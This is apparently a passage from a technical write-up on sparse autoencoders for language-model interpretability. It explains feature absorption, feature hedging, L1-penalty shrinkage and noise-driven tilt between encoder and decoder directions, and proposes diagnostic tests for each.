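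Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption without tying the weights. Their smaller groups of latents have to reconstruct inputs on their own, so reconstruction gets worse when a general latent fails to fire where it should. In the Pythia experiment by Costa and Tolooshams, untying the weights produced the largest positive interference between latents in all four designs, including Matryoshka, so absorption is probably not the only cause of that pattern. However, the experiment did not measure how much absorption remained.

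Some other remedies would be harder to interpret because they could change both how much interference the encoder has to suppress and how much absorption occurs. *C²R* (2026) penalizes activations more strongly for latents with similar decoder directions, and contrasts this with OrtSAE, which constrains the decoder weights themselves.

Before relying on these tests, we can try them on synthetic data, where the cause of the gap is known. The benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso has separate settings for overlap and hierarchy. Its standard version contains 128 trees of features, in which a feature can fire only if its parent does. Four datasets, with overlap, hierarchy, both or neither, would show how large a gap each cause produces alone and how large a gap they produce together. The benchmark can also make a feature's strength depend on its parent's, which should make full absorption easier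 because the two strengths then vary together.

### Feature hedging

The earlier toy tests showed that an SAE with too few latents can distort features without creating much of a gap between encoder and decoder directions. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso call this distortion feature hedging. A latent mixes in part of a correlated feature that has no latent of its own. Training to minimize reconstruction error causes this, because representing two features imperfectly can give a lower error than representing one perfectly.

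In one experiment on hedging, a single latent had to represent two orthogonal features. Feature 1 fired on 25 percent of inputs, and feature 2 fired only when feature 1 did, on a fifth of those inputs. For a linear autoencoder with one latent and no biases, the best direction is the one along which the inputs have the largest average squared projection, here (1, 0.24). In the trained SAE, feature 2's component was about a quarter as large as feature 1's in both the encoder and the decoder. Hedging leaves the cosine similarity between the encoder and decoder near 1 because the same direction is best for both.

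Hedging therefore cannot explain a low cosine between encoder and decoder directions, but it can complicate the comparison of decoder directions with true features. A decoder direction that contains a second feature may result from either hedging or absorption. Varying the SAE's width helps distinguish them, because hedging decreases as an SAE gets wider while absorption increases.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso also measured hedging by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and continuing to train it alongside an unchanged copy. If the old latents had been hedging, their decoder directions should lose the components that the new latents take over. Absorption by a new latent should change the old latent's encoder but not its decoder. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with 128 to 65,536 latents, hedging was much greater at 4,096 latents and below, but was still present at the largest size.

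One new latent responded to CSS stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most when it was added was for "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link such stylesheets. This fits hedging, since the old latent lost part of a related feature once that feature had its own latent.

Hedging and absorption can also hide each other, because in a feature hierarchy hedging adds a positive component of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder, while absorption adds a negative one. In a toy Matryoshka SAE with one general and three specific features, giving the smaller group's loss a weight of 0.25 made the two effects nearly cancel, and the resulting latents were almost correct. When the specific features had different frequencies, no single weight removed both effects, but the remaining errors were small.

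### Shrinkage from the L1 penalty

The L1 penalty also makes activations too small. If one latent is active and its feature has strength s, the loss is (s − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = s − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, strengths of 1 and 0.5 become activations of 0.9 and 0.4. For several active latents, the best activations are

z_S = (D_Sᵀ D_S)⁻¹ (D_Sᵀ x − (λ/2)1)

where 1 is a vector of ones. The penalty subtracts a constant from each activation and leaves the matrix that multiplies x unchanged. For a given set of active latents, the ideal encoder directions are still the dual directions, and a bias can produce the shrinkage. If the bias also has another role, a shorter encoder vector can achieve roughly the same effect.

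Shrinkage therefore affects the bias or the encoder's length, but not its direction. It shows up as activations that are consistently too low, with no change in the encoder–decoder cosine. Adjusting each latent's scale and bias while keeping its directions fixed should correct most of it. The sparsity penalty can still affect the cosine indirectly by encouraging absorption.

### Directions with strong background variation

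An encoder direction can also tilt away from variation that belongs to no other latent, as in Haufe and colleagues' brain-recording examples. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* proposes the related cause discussed earlier, that sparsity turns encoder directions away from typical activations.

The decoder direction limits how far interference suppression can lower its cosine with the encoder direction. If a share h of the decoder's squared length lies in noisy directions, and the encoder ignores those directions completely but otherwise matches the decoder, the cosine is √(1 − h). The cosine is about 0.95 when h is 9 percent and 0.5 when h is 75 percent.

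To test this, we find the 20 or so directions in which the SAE's reconstruction errors vary most, remove them from both w_i and d_i, and recalculate the cosine. If background noise caused the tilt, the cosine should rise close to 1. If other latents caused it, the cosine should change little unless their decoder directions also lie in the removed space. As a baseline, we remove 20 random directions instead, which would contain only about 2.6 percent of a random decoder's squared length in 768 dimensions.

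Some strong variation has its own latents. Dorrell discusses earlier work on Gemma 2 that found latents active on 10 to 50 percent of inputs, often in pairs with opposite decoder directions. In a simplified one-dimensional model, an SAE needs such a pair, one latent for each side of a central value, when a variable is active on more than half of inputs. Tilting an encoder direction away from these latents would count as interference suppression, even though it looks like noise avoidance. We should therefore check whether the noisy directions match the decoder directions of frequently active latents before attributing the tilt to noise.
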